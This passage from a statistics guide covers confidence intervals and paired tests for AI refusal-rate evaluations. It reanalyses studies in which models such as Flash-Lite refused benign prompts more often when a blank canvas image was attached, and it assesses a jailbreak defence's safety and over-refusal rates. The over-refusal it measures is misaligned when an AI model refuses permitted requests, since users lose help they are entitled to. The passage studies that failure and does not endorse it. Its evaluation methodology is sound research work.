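The Wilson intervals are 46.2% to 65.3% for black and 25.5% to 43.7% for white, and the correlation *φ* is 0.64. With these values, Newcombe's formula gives 13.7 to 29.7 points, as printed. This calculation leaves out the small correction to *φ* described earlier, which would change the interval to 13.4 to 29.9 points. The difference is trivial here, but a reader who tries to reproduce an interval needs to know which version the authors used.

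The paper's methods section states that every results table reports discordant counts, but the two main results tables omit them. Readers can sometimes work them out. Flash-Lite's refusals rose from 11 to 34 with the white canvas, and the paper gives a p-value of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Allowing for rounding, only splits of 23–0 and 24–1 fit. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper reports only that the change was not significant, so the split could be anything from 3–0 to 16–13.

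### What the interval covers

The interval of 13.7 to 29.7 points reflects how much the result could vary with a different sample of similar prompts. All 100 prompts were about deception or harassment, because Zhang and colleagues took them from the start of a file sorted by category. They noticed this and repeated the comparison between a white canvas and no image using 30 prompts from each of OR-Bench's ten categories.

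Flash-Lite's increase was 23 points on the original prompts and 34.7 points on the new ones. Assuming the 24 to 1 split, Newcombe's interval for the original increase is about 14 to 32 points, which excludes the new estimate. On the new prompts, the increase averaged 20 points for deception and harassment, the two topics in the original sample, and 38 points for the other eight categories. The original interval was therefore reasonable for those two topics but not for the whole benchmark.

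The interval also doesn't account for variation between images or models. When Zhang and colleagues attached an image of a sentence, Flash-Lite refused 57%, 62% or 71% of the prompts, depending on the sentence, compared with 38% for a blank image of the same size. The effect of colour also depended on the model. GPT-4o mini refused slightly less often with the black canvas than with the white one.

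Labelling errors are another possible source of bias. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5 mini, with human labels for 100 responses from an earlier study. The judge overestimated the refusal rate by 4.1 points for requests without images and 7.8 points for requests with images. The difference was 3.8 points, with an interval of −8.3 to 15.9. An error of 15.9 points would explain most of Flash-Lite's original 23-point increase but less than a third of Claude's 51-point increase. The human labels don't show whether the judge treated black and white canvases differently.

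Zhang and colleagues also ruled out input length as an explanation for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model converts an image into tokens, so a large canvas makes the input longer. When they added about 2,300 tokens of neutral text to each prompt, the refusal rate stayed at 54%. A white canvas that used the same number of tokens raised it to 86%. A reader can use the benign responses they released to check for effects of response length.

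### Judging a defence by separate intervals

Ma and colleagues give a separate interval for each system's safety rate, the share of harmful conversations in which its final reply was safe. With Qwen3-8B, the interval for one version of their defence did not overlap the interval for MUSE-D, the strongest competing method on average, in any of the five safety tests.

If the conversations are independent, this is good evidence of a difference. In large samples, two 95% intervals that don't overlap imply a difference significant at the 5% level, regardless of how the two systems' results are correlated. But the 516 conversations in one test were not independent, because they were made by using five kinds of attack on roughly a hundred harmful behaviours. The defence was safe in 97.1% of them and MUSE-D in 87.6%. If all five attacks on a behaviour had the same outcome, the test would have an effective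 sample size of about 103, and the two intervals would overlap slightly. Ma and colleagues allow for this clustering in the interval for the average of the five tests, but not in the interval for each test.

Separate intervals are less useful when they overlap, as they do for over-refusal. The defence refused 66 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (26.4%, Wilson interval 21.3% to 32.2%), and MUSE-D refused 51 (20.4%, Wilson interval 15.9% to 25.8%). A reader who relied on overlap might conclude that the defence did not clearly cause more over-refusal.

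The discordant counts would show whether it did. If the defence refused every prompt that MUSE-D refused, the split would be 15 to 0 and the exact p-value 0.00006. A split of 25 to 10 would give a p-value of 0.017. If the two systems never refused the same prompt, the split would be 66 to 51 and the p-value about 0.20. All three splits fit the published rates and intervals.

Ma and colleagues also introduce a small error by printing each interval as the observed rate plus or minus half the width of the Wilson interval, which is not centred on the observed rate. They report the untrained Llama model's over-refusal rate on XSTest as 10.0 ± 3.7%, which a reader would take to mean 6.3% to 13.7%, but the Wilson interval for 25 of 250 is 6.9% to 14.3%. Printing both limits avoids this problem.

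### What to report

The system cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, include some of what readers need. The table lists what a full report should contain.

| Item to report | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Separate counts for benign and harmful prompts | Letting the two kinds of error cancel |
| Source of the prompts, topics covered and number of distinct requests | Counting paraphrases as independent, or generalising to topics not tested |
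| Model version, system prompt, sampling settings and date | Treating one configuration as the only one |
| Responses per prompt and how the analysis combines them | Counting repeated responses as new prompts |
| Numbers of missing, blocked and truncated responses | Treating technical failures as refusals or safe answers |
| Definition of a refusal, and the judge's errors on each system's responses | Mistaking differential labelling error for a difference in behaviour |
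| Lengths of refusals and answers, reported separately | Overlooking a judge that mislabels long or short responses |
| All four counts in the paired table | Relying on overlapping intervals |
| Difference in rates, with an interval and the name of its method | Treating a small p-value as a large effect |
| Results from a second run, judge or system prompt | Treating a within-draw interval as the whole uncertainty |
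| Main comparison, number of tests and any equivalence margin | Selecting the best result, or treating a null result as proof of no difference |

An evaluator who is short of space should report the four paired counts first, because readers can use them to calculate both refusal rates, their Wilson intervals, the difference and its interval, and either version of the McNemar p-value. Dahir's comparison of English and Somali prompts gives enough information to do this for every model. The evaluator should also publish each prompt's label and the request the prompt belongs to, so that readers can correct for clustering.

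### The running example as a results paragraph

The paragraph below reports the comparison of A and B. It assumes that the 200 prompts are separate requests and that 4 of A's 14 discordant refusals were mislabelled answers, as in the earlier example.

> Systems A and B each gave one response to the same 200 benign prompts, with the same system prompt and a token limit that no response reached. A phrase search labelled 24 of A's responses as refusals (12%, 95% Wilson interval 8.2% to 17.2%) and 14 of B's (7%, 4.2% to 11.4%). Both systems refused 10 prompts, A alone refused 14, B alone 4, and neither refused 172. A's refusal rate was 5.0 percentage points higher (95% Newcombe interval 0.7 to 9.6, McNemar mid-p = 0.019). Two people then read both responses to the 18 discordant prompts, without knowing which system wrote them, and found that 4 of A's responses labelled as refusals were full answers.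 Correcting these labels reduces the difference to 3.0 points (−0.9 to 7.2, mid-p = 0.12). The intervals allow for a different choice of similar prompts and for random variation in the responses, but not for other system prompts or model versions. We did not test harmful prompts.

After correction, the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a refusal rate 7 points higher for A.

### Software

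SciPy computes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, and its binomial test gives the exact p-value for A and B from the discordant counts of 14 and 4. SciPy has no function for McNemar's test, so the user has to build the paired table first. Another Python library, statsmodels, includes McNemar's test and the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections.

*evalci* takes a table with one row per response and can read the output of two widely used evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. It calculates Wilson intervals, cluster bootstraps and corrections for multiple tests. For McNemar's test, it uses exact probabilities if there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and an approximation otherwise.

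The paper describing *evalci* mentions neither mid-p values nor Newcombe's interval. For paired differences, *evalci* offers a bootstrap interval, which has the zero-width problem described earlier. The ratesci package offers several other intervals for paired data, and Newcombe's formula is short enough to put in a spreadsheet.

The standard sample-size formula in *evalci* is for two independent groups. To detect a difference between true refusal rates of 12% and 7% with 80% power, such a formula gives about 535 prompts per system. If the systems answer the same prompts and disagree on 9% of them, about 280 prompts are enough. *evalci* can account for the correlation between systems, but only through a simulation that its documentation describes as indicative.
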